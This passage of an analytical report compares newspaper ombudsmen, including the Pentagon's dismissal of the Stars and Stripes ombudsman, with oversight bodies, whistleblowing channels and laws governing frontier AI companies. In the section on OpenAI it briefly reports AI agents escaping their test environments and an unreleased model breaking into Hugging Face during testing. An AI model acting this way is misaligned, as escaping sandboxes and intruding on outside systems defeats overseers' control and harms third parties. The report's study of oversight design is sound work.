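Appointment from outside explains much less of the difference between the cases. Green came from a university and Weinstein from a think tank, so neither had friends in the newsroom to protect. But an ombudsman can be an outsider to the journalists and still know the executives, as Weinstein did. For Weinstein, distance from the executives matters more, because complaints about Weiss are also complaints about the managers who chose her.

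Tenure does not explain the difference either. Green had a job to return to and Okrent had a fixed leaving date, so neither had to please an editor to be renewed. Paramount had promised a federal regulator to keep the CBS News post for at least two years, a protection the other two posts lacked, yet the CBS ombudsman stayed publicly silent.

Reporting to someone above the news division did little to help Weinstein, because the main accusation in 2025 and 2026 was that the owners or their chosen editor had interfered. Calame had the same problem once the publisher sided with the executive editor.

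Ombudsmen working under nearly the same terms could get very different access. Okrent and Calame held the same post under the same executive editor, Keller, yet Okrent could interview nearly two dozen people while Calame was met with silence. This was probably because Keller had not been in charge during the Iraq coverage, whereas he had made the final decision to hold the eavesdropping story. An editor's own involvement cannot be the whole explanation, because Bradlee had approved "Jimmy's World" and still gave Green access to the newsroom. By then, though, Cooke had confessed and the facts were coming out anyway.

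These cases can't be used to estimate how often ombudsmen stand up to their employers. The newspaper cases are famous because an ombudsman published something. If another public editor sent 28 questions, got no answers and let the matter drop, there would be no column about it. CBS News is included because it contrasts sharply with the newspapers, but it differs from them in more than the right to publish. Weinstein reportedly had one scheduled day a month, and his position came out of a political dispute. He might have written nothing critical even with a weekly column.

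Green's report is enough to show that a critic on the payroll can blame the boss, and Calame's column is enough to show that the threat of publicity does not always get an answer. The three newspaper cases also share a weakness that better terms might not have fixed, which is that Green, Okrent and Calame each explained or confirmed a failure that someone else had already exposed. There were warning signs at the *Post* for more than six months, but the people who saw them told each other, or an editor who did not want to believe them.

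## Case reports: ombudsmen dismissed and posts abolished

Green, Okrent and Calame all embarrassed their employers, and none lost his job for it. An employer who wants to stop such criticism can dismiss the ombudsman or abolish the position. In April 2026 the Pentagon dismissed the ombudsman of *Stars and Stripes*, the American military's newspaper, but kept the position in its rules. The *Washington Post* abolished the position in 2013, and the *New York Times* did so in 2017.

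### An ombudsman who reported to Congress

*Stars and Stripes* belongs to the Department of Defense, which employs its journalists and typically pays 35 to 45% of its costs. According to Jacqueline Smith, the paper's thirteenth ombudsman, Congress became alarmed in the late 1980s that military personnel were trying to suppress unfavourable news, including news of the Iran-Contra affair, in which American officials secretly sold arms to Iran. She says Congress responded by requiring the paper to be editorially independent and creating an ombudsman to watch for interference and report to Congress at least once a year. Smith dates the post to 1991, but it must have existed in some form earlier, because Vinch (1990) quoted the paper's "new ombudsman" in its European edition in January 1990. That ombudsman wanted military officers to stay in charge of the paper but civilian editors to control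 the news.

Most news ombudsmen judge the newsroom on behalf of the public. Smith responded to readers too, but her main duty was to protect the newsroom from its owner. If a commander kept a reporter out of a meeting, for example, she would contact someone to explain the paper's mission. In *Stars and Stripes ombudsman on 'refocus'* (Carpenter, 2026), she said she answered to the House Armed Services Committee and to nobody at the paper.

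This gave her a reporting line outside the organisation, which even the *Guardian*'s readers' editor does not have. But the Department of Defense employed her and had written the terms of her job in its directive *Stars and Stripes (S&S) Newspapers and Business Operations* (1993). The directive defined the ombudsman as a journalist from outside the department, hired for three years, who would independently advise Congress as well as commanders and the paper's managers. Neither that definition nor the clause on hiring set any grounds for dismissal.

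### Smith's columns and her dismissal

Smith got the job in December 2023, after three interviews and against a field of 20 applicants. She saw no interference from the Trump administration for almost a year after it took office. On 15 January 2026, Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman and head of public affairs, announced on social media that the department would "refocus" the paper away from "woke distractions".

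On the same day, the department withdrew a rule that would have put the paper's independence into federal regulations. The rule had taken years to prepare and was close to publication. Without it, the paper's protection still depended on a directive that the department alone could rewrite. Smith warned in a column a few days later that the paper could become a public-relations arm of the Pentagon. She repeated the warning in interviews and to staff of the House and Senate Armed Services committees.

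On 9 March the deputy defense secretary, Stephen Feinberg, issued an eight-page memo on the paper's future. Stars and Stripes (2026) reported that the memo affirmed the paper's independence but limited the use of news-agency stories, banned comics and required content to be consistent with "good order and discipline", a phrase from military law. According to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth targets news outlets, leakers* (2026), the memo also required Smith, the ombudsman, to send the department's legislative affairs office whatever she had previously sent straight to Congress. The department would therefore see any complaint about itself before Congress did.

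On 8 April Smith published a column telling readers that Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, no longer wanted them to see cartoons in the paper. On 21 April the publisher, Max Lederer, told her that he had received notice from Parnell of her dismissal. According to her last column, *Ombudsman* (Smith, 2026), the form she received gave 28 April as her last day, gave no reason for the dismissal, and included the sentence "This action is not grievable." Her term had about eight months left.

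The Pentagon did not answer questions about why it dismissed Smith. It confirmed that she had been "relieved of her duties", according to *Pentagon fires ombudsman overseeing military newspaper after calling it ‘woke’*, a *Washington Post* report published by The Philadelphia Inquirer. Smith believes she was dismissed for speaking out, and the circumstances support her. The notice came from the office of the man whose plans she had attacked, 13 days after her column on cartoons. Poor work is an unlikely explanation, since Lederer called her "exceptionally diligent and thoughtful" in an email to staff. No court has ruled on the motive, but retaliation seems by far the most likely one.

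Carpenter had asked Smith in February about the Pentagon's best argument, that an owner may decide what its newspaper prints. She replied that taxpayers pay for part of the paper and that Congress requires its independence. This answers the argument well for news coverage but much less well for her own job, because a rule against interfering with the news does not limit the owner's power to dismiss the person who reports the interference.

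Smith lost her job despite her right to publish, but that right let her tell readers how it happened. She used her few days' notice to write a final column that gave the wording of the dismissal form, the dates of the letters from Congress and her own view of the motive. Lederer also passed Smith's farewell message on to the staff. If Smith had been able to report only privately, as the CBS News ombudsman does, the department could have described her dismissal as a routine change of personnel.

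### Congress and the courts

Members of Congress had protested before the dismissal. On 8 April, six Democrats on the Senate Armed Services Committee, including Warren and Blumenthal, urged the Pentagon to withdraw the March memo, including the new route for the ombudsman's reports. A week later, Representative Jamie Raskin and 38 other House members reminded Hegseth that the ombudsman reported directly to Congress to prevent interference from his department. The Pentagon dismissed Smith six days after that. According to The Hill's *Pentagon response to Stars and Stripes oversight renews fears over outlet’s independence* (2026), Parnell wrote to lawmakers that day that the paper had to operate within the March rules.

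Senator Jeanne Shaheen led an effort to introduce a bill protecting the paper from censorship. In August she, Richard Blumenthal and Elizabeth Warren sent Hegseth another letter (Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee, 2026). They cited Smith's dismissal, but their questions were about a newer problem, a public affairs officer whom the department had installed as the publisher's deputy.

None of this got Smith her job back. All the senators who signed these letters were Democrats, and Republicans controlled both chambers. Answering to an outside body protects an ombudsman only if that body is willing to confront the employer, and a legislature may not be willing when the employer belongs to the majority's party.

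Smith sued in June 2026, arguing that the Pentagon had violated her right to free speech, and asked the court to reinstate her for the rest of her term. On 6 October Judge Amit Mehta refused but let the lawsuit continue. He concluded that she had written the column as part of her official duties, so the First Amendment did not protect it. A month earlier, another judge had reasoned similarly about a *Stars and Stripes* editor and reporter, treating the approved interviews they had given on the paper's behalf as official duties rather than private speech (Kunzelman, 2026, *Judge refuses to block Pentagon from firing Stars and Stripes staffers*).

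Under this rule, an ombudsman fired over a column has a weaker constitutional claim the more clearly the column was part of the job. Mehta was uneasy about applying the rule to every journalist the government employs, because it could make the First Amendment "a hollow promise" for them. An ombudsman at a private company could not rely on the First Amendment against the employer, since it restrains only the government. For either kind of ombudsman, protection has to come from a contract or a statute.

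Smith's term was due to end in December, so once the judge refused to reinstate her in October, she had almost no chance of returning to work before it ended. She could still win the case, but by then the Pentagon would have gone the remaining months of her term without her.

### What remained of the post

Smith thought the Pentagon was trying to get around Congress by removing her while keeping her position. The rules that followed fit this view fairly well. On 21 August, the Department of War's *Stars and Stripes Media Organization* (2026) replaced the 1993 directive and the March memo. (Department of War is the administration's preferred name for the Department of Defense.) Parnell approved the new rules himself. The table compares their terms for the ombudsman with the earlier ones.

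| Term | 1993 directive | August 2026 instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | The head of the department's information service selects and employs the ombudsman | The publisher recommends candidates and the head of public affairs approves one |
| Length of term | Three years | No more than three years |
| Advice | To Congress, commanders and the paper's managers | To the publisher and the department's leadership |
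| Reports to Congress | Sent directly, until the March memo | Prepared in coordination with the publisher and two Pentagon offices, then sent through the department |

The change from "three years" to "no more than three years" means the term no longer has a guaranteed length, so the department could hire an ombudsman for six months and still follow its own rules. The section on the ombudsman contains no grounds for dismissal and no right to a column.

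Other parts of the instruction are better than Smith's supporters might have feared. The ombudsman must still come from outside the department. Officials may attach clearly marked comments to the ombudsman's reports, but may not alter a report without the ombudsman's agreement. The instruction also narrows the rule on "good order and discipline" so that it does not cover critical analysis of policy, and it allows syndicated comic strips again, though not editorial cartoons. The comics may have returned partly because of Smith's column, the senators' letters or a lawsuit that two members of the paper's advisory board had filed in June.

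Those two board members, Suki Dardarian and Bill Church, were journalists from outside the government. Under the August instruction, only federal employees and active-duty service members can belong to the paper's advisory group, and the head of public affairs must agree to each appointment. The publisher may still consult outside experts. A company could likewise keep an advisory board but change who may sit on it.

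On the day the instruction took effect, the Pentagon also dismissed Lederer, who had just announced his retirement, along with the editor-in-chief, Erik Slavin, and the reporter Lara Korte. In *Stars and Stripes editor, reporter fired for insubordination after doing CBS interview* (Noveck, 2026), Slavin said he was dismissed for telling CBS News that censorship would cross a red line. In October Parnell named Christian Devine, a Pentagon public affairs official, as acting publisher. *Pentagon names public affairs official Stars and Stripes acting publisher* (Fischer, Demarest and Falconer, 2026) reported that Devine kept his public affairs role. Parnell praised Devine's commitment to the paper's independence. But under the August rules, Devine would recommend the next ombudsman and Parnell would approve the choice, so the public affairs office would control both steps.

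Lederer had told staff in April that Parnell would search for Smith's successor. No successor appears in the Freedom of the Press Foundation's chronicle of the dispute, which runs to 10 November 2026, so the post had probably been empty for more than six months by then. Leaving a post unfilled can have much the same effect as abolishing it, even when the employer isn't allowed to abolish it.

### Abolition at the Washington Post and the New York Times

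The *Washington Post* and the *New York Times* had no such mandate from Congress to get around. According to Poynter, Marty Baron, the executive editor who abolished the *Post*'s position, had said that plenty of people outside the newsroom already criticised its journalism. Baron had clashed with an ombudsman at the *Boston Globe*, so he may also have been less attached to the role than some of his predecessors.

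Arthur Sulzberger, publisher of the *Times*, made the same argument at greater length in a 2017 memo. He wrote that the paper's social media followers and readers across the internet had together become a watchdog "more vigilant and forceful than one person could ever be". He said the paper had a duty to listen to all of them instead of channelling their voice through one office.

Many people in the field suspected that news organizations cut ombudsmen to save money. Jeffrey Dvorkin told Poynter that the decline of ombudsmen in North America had mainly economic causes and was a mistake. Michael Getler, the *Post*'s ombudsman from 2000 to 2005, wrote for the European Journalism Observatory that cutting the post saved a salary probably as large as a senior editor's and removed a frequent "pain-in-the-neck". He also noted that the number of ombudsmen fell fastest after 2008, when the recession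 hit newspapers' finances. Social media was growing in the same years, so we can't tell from the timing whether money or social media explains the decline. Ben Smith, then editor-in-chief of BuzzFeed, combined the two explanations when he said that "we don't actually have to pay people to criticize us".

The *Post* replaced its ombudsman with a part-time reader representative who handled the mail, and the *Times* replaced its own with a Reader Center run by the paper's staff. Saving money cannot be the whole explanation, because both papers kept paying people to deal with readers after they stopped paying for an independent critic with a guaranteed column.

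### Whether online critics can do the job

Sulzberger was right about one important part of the job, which is noticing that something is wrong. Thousands of readers know more between them than any ombudsman. In the scandals over Janet Cooke and Iraq's weapons, outsiders spotted the failures before an ombudsman wrote about them.

Readers could see that the *Times* had printed false stories about Iraq, but unlike Daniel Okrent, they could not question the people who had worked on the stories to find out how the failure happened. Getler argued that an ombudsman has a better chance than outside critics of getting editors to explain themselves on the record. Byron Calame persisted over the eavesdropping story and eventually got an answer, which is some evidence for this.

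Getler also thought that a fair amount of the criticism was wrong and came from partisans who wanted to damage a news organisation rather than improve it, though he granted that some was "very good and penetrating". An ombudsman can tell readers which accusations are justified, and defend the paper against those that are not. Getler added that journalists read their own ombudsman because they know colleagues and readers will, while they may ignore a stranger online. He was hardly neutral after 17 years as an ombudsman, but newsroom staff have good reason to pay attention to a critic whose column appears in their own paper.

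Elizabeth Jensen, then NPR's public editor, said an ombudsman can decide that a problem has gone on too long and keep returning to it, which she did not see as Twitter's role. A large online audience can criticize a paper fiercely for two days and then move on, and nobody in it has a duty to check whether the paper kept its promises.

Poynter found in 2017 that ombudsmen were becoming more common in Latin America and parts of Europe, and that those in Germany were trying to set up a network. This is evidence against Sulzberger's view that online criticism makes ombudsmen unnecessary, because if he were right, the post should have declined wherever people use social media. The evidence is only moderate, because the one count Poynter cites, of at least 30 ombudsmen at Latin American media organisations, dates from early 2010. Tarmu Tammerk, the ombudsman of Estonia's public broadcaster, also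 attributed the growth partly to democratisation, and news organisations in newer democracies may want an ombudsman for reasons that matter less to the *Times*.

On balance, online critics can do a good job of raising the complaints that readers used to send to the ombudsman, but they are a poor substitute for the ombudsman's access to the paper's staff. Sulzberger's argument would have been stronger if the *Times* had promised to answer the serious questions these critics raised, or had given an outsider the right to question its staff. A staff-run reader centre can choose which questions to answer, and its staff work for the managers whose decisions readers may want to question.

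### Protecting the ombudsman and protecting the post

Smith had a fixed term, but the Pentagon ended it early with a form that gave no reasons. A fixed term offers little protection if the employer can dismiss without cause. Limits on the grounds for dismissal, like those Clark Hoyt had at the *New York Times*, would have made such a notice much harder to defend. But they would not have stopped the *Times* from abolishing the post in 2017, because an employer can abolish a post without accusing anyone of anything. The *Post* let its last ombudsman's contract run out.

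A post is harder to abolish when someone other than the employer has to agree. An act of parliament protects the ombudsman's post at Estonia's public broadcaster in this way. Congress's mandate seems to have done the same at *Stars and Stripes*, where the Pentagon left the post in its rules. But the mandate did not prevent the Pentagon from dismissing the ombudsman, rewriting the job and leaving it vacant.

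The *Stars and Stripes* case has limited value as a general guide. Few employers would remove an ombudsman, an editor and a publisher within four months, and stronger terms for the ombudsman alone would probably not have kept the paper independent. Smith's dismissal is still good evidence that the ombudsman's criticism was causing trouble for the employer, which otherwise had little reason to fire a critic. Ombudsmen who serve out their terms quietly are harder to judge, because their jobs may have been secure or they may have written nothing that tested that security.

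### The American posts that survive

Most of the American ombudsman posts that remained in 2021 were in public media, according to Nieman Lab. NPR still has its public editor. The planned move to a university host should put some distance between the public editor and NPR's managers, though the post may then depend on the partnership lasting. PBS, the public television network, made Getler its first ombudsman after he left the *Post*, and he stayed for almost 12 years. It is unclear whether PBS still had an ombudsman at the end of 2026.

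## Written terms: oversight posts and boards at AI companies

Some oversight bodies at AI companies can stop a product before it comes out, a power that news ombudsmen lacked. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can halt the release of a model, whereas the *Guardian*'s readers' editor could order a correction only after the paper had printed the mistake. But the AI bodies have much less power to publish than the ombudsmen did. None of the terms described below gives a frontier AI company's own safety body the right to publish findings without the company's permission.

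The table compares the main bodies on the five terms of office. A dash marks a term missing from the documents and accounts discussed in this section. Meta's Oversight Board is included for comparison, although it judges social media posts and not the safety of AI models.

| Body | Appointment | Removal and tenure | Reporting line | Publication right | Access and resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
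| OpenAI SSC | From the OpenAI Foundation's directors | No known protection for members; the Foundation's board can presumably replace them | Foundation's board | None known | Can require reports from OpenAI's leadership; no known staff of its own |
| OpenAI Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI's leadership | One-year terms, which the leadership can renew | OpenAI's leadership | None known, but it considers disputes over disclosing incidents | Reviews test results and safeguards |
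| Outside assessors at OpenAI | Staff of four outside organisations | — | — | Subject to OpenAI's rules on publication | Some internal models and processes; limited contact with staff |
| Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust | Sitting trustees elect new ones | One-year terms; a large majority of shareholders can change the Trust itself | — | Commentary in Anthropic's annual report | — |
| Anthropic Responsible Scaling Officer | — | — | Notifies the board of serious breaches | None known | Receives staff reports of breaches |
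| Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council | — | — | — | — | Reviews how the company applies its safety framework |
| Meta Oversight Board | Trustees of a separate trust | Three-year terms; trustees cannot remove members over their decisions | Separate trust | Publishes its decisions | Own staff, paid through the trust |

### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. Since a restructuring in October 2025, the Foundation has controlled OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose). The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is a committee of the Foundation's board, and the Foundation says the committee's remit is safety and security practices "across all of OpenAI". The committee therefore sits above the company's chief executive, roughly the level to which Sunderland wanted ombudsmen to report.

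The SSC could already delay a release before the restructuring, according to OpenAI (2025). A company can withdraw a power that it has granted voluntarily, but this one now rests on agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had reviewed the restructuring. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of legal and AI policy advocates critical of the restructuring, counts 20 concessions in the two agreements. Six of them matter most for oversight:

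- The SSC can require the company to reduce a risk, if necessary by halting a model's release, and has a contractual right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security.
- When the company's directors decide safety and security matters, they must consider only OpenAI's mission and not the financial interests of shareholders.
- Only the Foundation can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them.
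- The SSC's chair sits on the Foundation's board alone, but may observe meetings of the company's board.
- The company must give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge.
- The company must publish a report at least once a year on its progress towards the mission.

On paper, this is far more power than any news ombudsman had, but its reach is unclear. When Not For Private Gain reported in September 2026, OpenAI had not published the contract behind the approval right or the board resolution that sets out the SSC's authority, nor had it explained which decisions count as "safety and security". The committee can stop a public release, but outsiders cannot tell whether the company needs its approval to test a dangerous model internally.

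According to Not For Private Gain, the agreements don't limit the removal of individual SSC members. A board can normally replace the members of its own committees, and at the time every Foundation director except the SSC's chair, Zico Kolter, also sat on the company's board. So most of the people who could replace an SSC member were directors of the company that member was overseeing.

The agreements partly addressed this problem by requiring that, within a year of the restructuring, a second director serve only on the Foundation's board. In September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC, and made him a non-voting observer on the company's board, which appears to meet the requirement. Christiano led alignment research (on making AI systems act as people intend) at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and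 he advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Foundation says that in his government role he will recuse himself from all matters involving OpenAI and all evaluations of models.

His appointment gives the committee another member who can judge technical evidence and has no duty to the company's shareholders. It does not change who controls the committee's membership, since two directors cannot outvote the rest of the board. He is also part-time, and as far as Not For Private Gain could establish, the committee had no staff of its own. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in 2026 that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". Part-time directors can do useful work without a large staff if they get honest reports. But they will depend on the company to tell them what needs investigating,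 as an ombudsman would if editors chose which complaints to pass on.

The company writes the annual report, so the report can't replace a right to publish. The public learned of two formal requests by the SSC to delay models only because Kolter mentioned them while testifying in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

The attorneys general can learn more than the public can. Leaders of the Foundation and the company must meet with them regularly, and the California office can hire experts at the Foundation's expense. Like the *Stars and Stripes* ombudsman's channel to Congress, this access helps only if the officials are willing to confront the company. California's officials probably are. In November 2026 the state sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which AI agents escaped their test environments, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

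### The Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) works inside the company and sees much more of the detail. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, staff compile one report on what a new model can do and another on the planned safeguards. The SAG reviews both and judges whether the safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. It can then recommend release, ask for more tests or recommend stronger safeguards.

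The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision. The chief executive also appoints the SAG's members and chair. Members serve one-year terms, which the leadership may renew. The framework lets leaders decide without the SAG, so the group cannot "filibuster" by delaying. The Foundation's SSC can review these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

These terms are weaker than those of most of the well-protected ombudsmen. Members are never more than a year from renewal, and the person who decides whether to renew them is the one whose plans they have been assessing. This matters a lot if OpenAI cites the group's approval as evidence that a release was safe, but less if the group's main job is to give technical advice, as YLE's head of journalistic standards gave editorial advice.

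One clause partly makes up for this by letting employees ask for a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, within limits for very sensitive information. A chief executive who overruled the SAG would therefore risk many colleagues finding out. OpenAI also promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, but it can redact or summarise what it publishes, and the framework does not require it to disclose that the SAG disagreed.

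The SAG's role also has little support in law. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document to satisfy California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI can face penalties under SB 53 for breaking this document's rules, but that the document leaves out the SAG's responsibility for deciding whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. The document mentions the SAG mostly as a source of recommendations and refers readers to the older framework for details. OpenAI must publish material changes to the newer document, with reasons, within 30 days. It must also present them to the SSC and to the directors of its Irish subsidiary "for oversight", which may not require their approval.

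The older terms may not last. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, after an unreleased model broke into the AI company Hugging Face during testing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI thought the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building.

OpenAI described newer arrangements on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. EconoTimes reported that models and their safeguards must now pass one safety review before they move from research to employee use and another before public release. Employees can also flag a safety incident for possible public disclosure, and disagreements over disclosure go to the SAG.

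This procedure is the closest thing to a publication right in OpenAI's published terms, but it falls well short of one because staff can only ask the company to publish, whereas an ombudsman with a column can publish without asking. The procedure would be stronger if the SAG's members were not appointed by the executives whom a disclosure might embarrass. Still, OpenAI has created a formal way to raise the question of publication, which managers could otherwise settle by doing nothing.

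### Concerns from OpenAI's staff

Any employee or contractor can also report a problem under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January. The Compliance team runs the channel, which includes an "Integrity Line" for anonymous reports, in place since April 2024. The policy forbids retaliation, including subtle forms such as isolating someone for speaking up.

The policy treats misconduct and safety concerns differently:

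| Step | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Broken laws or policies, including intentional breaches of AI safety policy | Any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could cause harm |
| Acknowledgement | Within two business days, as a target | No stated deadline |
| Handling | An investigator gathers documents and interviews people | Compliance consults experts and may escalate the concern |
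| Update | Normally within 30 days | When the review has concluded |
| Question to settle | Whether someone broke a law or policy | Whether the right people are deciding with enough information |

OpenAI states that a review of a safety concern is not a formal investigation. Compliance can pass the concern to senior leaders, the SAG or the SSC, or it can conclude that the appropriate people have already considered it. In a newsroom, this would be closer to checking that an editor has read a reader's complaint than to ruling on whether the story was wrong.

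There is a sensible reason for this. Safety researchers disagree in good faith about how dangerous a model is, and a compliance officer is poorly placed to decide who is right. But the policy's examples of safety concerns include breaches of the Preparedness Framework, a written standard that someone could check the company against. OpenAI promised in that framework to "track and appropriately investigate" reported breaches. An employee who suspects an accidental breach may reasonably be unsure which document applies.

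The policy gives the compliance team no protection of its own, so an employee who distrusts senior management has to trust a department that presumably answers to those same managers. Compliance cannot make up for this by publishing, because it shares reports only with the people who need to know. It tells the person who raised the concern as much about the outcome as it thinks appropriate.

Employees may go to an outside authority, such as the California attorney general or Congress, without telling OpenAI first, but they may not simply go to the press. The policy lists leaks to the media as misconduct, and OpenAI (2026) explained that confidentiality agreements still forbid current and former staff to reveal trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures. These restrictions would be unremarkable at most companies, but at OpenAI they mean that staff with serious concerns have no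 general right to inform the public.

### Outsiders with access to OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced a pilot in which staff of four outside research organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its safety work from the inside. The announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, covers dispute resolution, disclosure of conflicts of interest, and when the assessors may publish. Outside the pilot, these researchers depend on someone other than OpenAI for pay or promotion, so they have less reason than an employee to fear its managers, although they may still want to be invited back.

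The weak point is the assessors' limited access to staff and internal messages. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee approaches Apollo without having been approved by OpenAI in advance, Apollo must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

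NPR also reported OpenAI's reply that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. OpenAI has good reasons to protect its most sensitive technology, but the rule on conversations is harder to defend because it would deter the kind of source that Chacón and Sullivan relied on. An employee with a tip is unlikely to pass it on if the employer must first join the conversation.

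OpenAI has also used advisory groups for narrower subjects. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported plans for a "Frontier Risk Council" of experienced cybersecurity practitioners who would work closely with the company's teams. Such a group may well improve the company's defences, but collaborating with a company is a different task from criticising it, and the council's announced purpose did not include reporting to the public.

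### Anthropic's trustees and its Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but no nonprofit controls it. It has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees choose some of the company's directors and have no financial stake in it. In 2023, Anthropic said the Trust would have five trustees with one-year terms. Sitting trustees would elect new ones, and over time the Trust would gain the right to choose a majority of the board.

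Management has less influence over appointments under this arrangement than under OpenAI's, since executives do not pick the trustees and the Trust would eventually choose most directors. The short terms do less harm than at the SAG because fellow trustees decide who stays.

The Trust itself is less secure than its members. Under the 2023 design, a sufficiently large majority of shareholders could change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. A trustee might therefore keep the post while shareholders took away its powers, the same gap as in Hoyt's terms at the *New York Times*. Anthropic has since prepared to sell shares to the public, and its *Announcements* lists the start of its presentations to investors on 10 November 2026. Companies often revise their charters before a listing, so the required majority may have changed. Either way, who the shareholders are will matter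 more to the Trust than it did in 2023.

The Trust mostly influences safety through the directors it chooses, but it also has a direct role in some decisions. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, allows the company to go ahead with a model partly because the model adds little to the risk that other companies' models already pose. In such cases, both the board and the Trust must approve, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. This check is unusually well placed because managers under commercial pressure will find it easy to accept the argument that competitors are doing it anyway.

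The trustees have an outlet that the SSC seems to lack. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with a commentary from the Trust, and the company intends to publish such a report every year. But including the commentary does not establish that the trustees could publish something the company wanted to withhold. The *Guardian*'s terms did establish this for its readers' editor.

The Responsible Scaling Officer comes closest to being a single named person responsible for safety rules at Anthropic. Under the 2025 version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, the officer and the chief executive jointly approved decisions to train or release models. The officer also interpreted the policy, received staff reports of breaches and told the board about serious ones. In 2024 Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer.

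A senior founder can get things done that an outsider could not, and can probably refuse the chief executive more easily than a junior employee can. But the role combines approving a model with receiving complaints about the approval, and Sunderland wanted to keep such tasks apart. To address this conflict, the 2025 policy provided a route to the board for reports about the officer's own conduct. It included no fixed term, no limits on dismissal and no right to publish.

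Anthropic has revised its framework several times since then. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July and includes rules for publishing and redacting the company's Risk Reports, and for choosing outside reviewers and giving them access. In March 2026 Anthropic also published an updated policy on reporting breaches and preventing retaliation, which added reporting channels and let employees make informal inquiries about possible violations.

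The informal route should help, because people often have a suspicion before they have evidence, as the reporters who doubted "Jimmy's World" did. Anthropic's channel is narrower than OpenAI's, though, because it concerns breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. An employee who thought Anthropic was following the policy but the policy was too weak would have no breach to report.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

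Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, internal councils such as the AGI Safety Council or the Responsibility and Safety Council review and approve the plan for dealing with a model that reaches a warning threshold. The AGI Safety Council also periodically reviews how the company applies the framework. But the framework does not specify who appoints members of these councils, who can remove them, or whether they can publish anything. It is therefore unclear whether the councils are a serious check on managers or consist entirely of those managers.

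Microsoft's framework, also from 2025, leaves release decisions to executive officers or their delegates. Employees can raise concerns about the framework anonymously through the company's ordinary reporting channels, with protection from retaliation. xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 refers to "risk owners" responsible for particular dangers and to protection for employees who tell government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. Neither document creates an independent critic or describes terms of office for the people it makes responsible.

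Meta's 2025 framework likewise keeps decisions about frontier models with the company's own reviewers and leaders. Yet Meta also created the best-protected body in the table, the Oversight Board, which began work in 2020 and hears appeals about posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta pays for the Board through a separate trust, and under the charter, the trustees can remove members for breaking a code of conduct but not for their decisions. The Board publishes its decisions, and Meta must carry out its rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law.

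The Oversight Board does not decide whether Meta should train or release a model, so it provides no oversight of frontier AI safety. Its existence still weakens the argument that a technology company cannot accept such terms. Meta may have accepted them more easily because a ruling about a single post rarely costs the company much, whereas halting a model could waste months of work and a very large investment.

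Campaigners have concentrated on getting companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, a more modest demand than an independent board. In 2025 the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports people working at AI companies, led a coalition asking frontier companies to do this. OpenAI was then the only one to have published a full policy, and Anthropic has since published its own. Employees can usually read their employer's policy anyway, but publication lets lawyers and outsiders find gaps before someone's job depends on them. OpenAI's distinction between misconduct and safety concerns is a good example. A published policy doesn't show whether managers want to hear the reports, and the charter of one Dutch readers' editor had the same limitation.

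### SB 53 and the EU AI Act

Two laws give some of these promises legal force. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It forbids developers of frontier models to retaliate against "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The protection applies if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Broadly, that means a risk that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

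Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel for covered employees. The company must give the person who made a report monthly updates, a stricter requirement than the safety track of OpenAI's policy, which promises an update only after a review ends. At least once a quarter, the company must also share reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those accused of wrongdoing. If a covered employee sues and shows that their report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons without the report.

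SB 53 does not create a named oversight post or stop a company from abolishing one. A safety ombudsperson on a company's staff would probably be a covered employee, but the law protects only reports made to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It does not cover public statements, so it would do little for an ombudsperson dismissed over a column like Jacqueline Smith's. The law also seems not to protect outside advisers and directors who are not employees.

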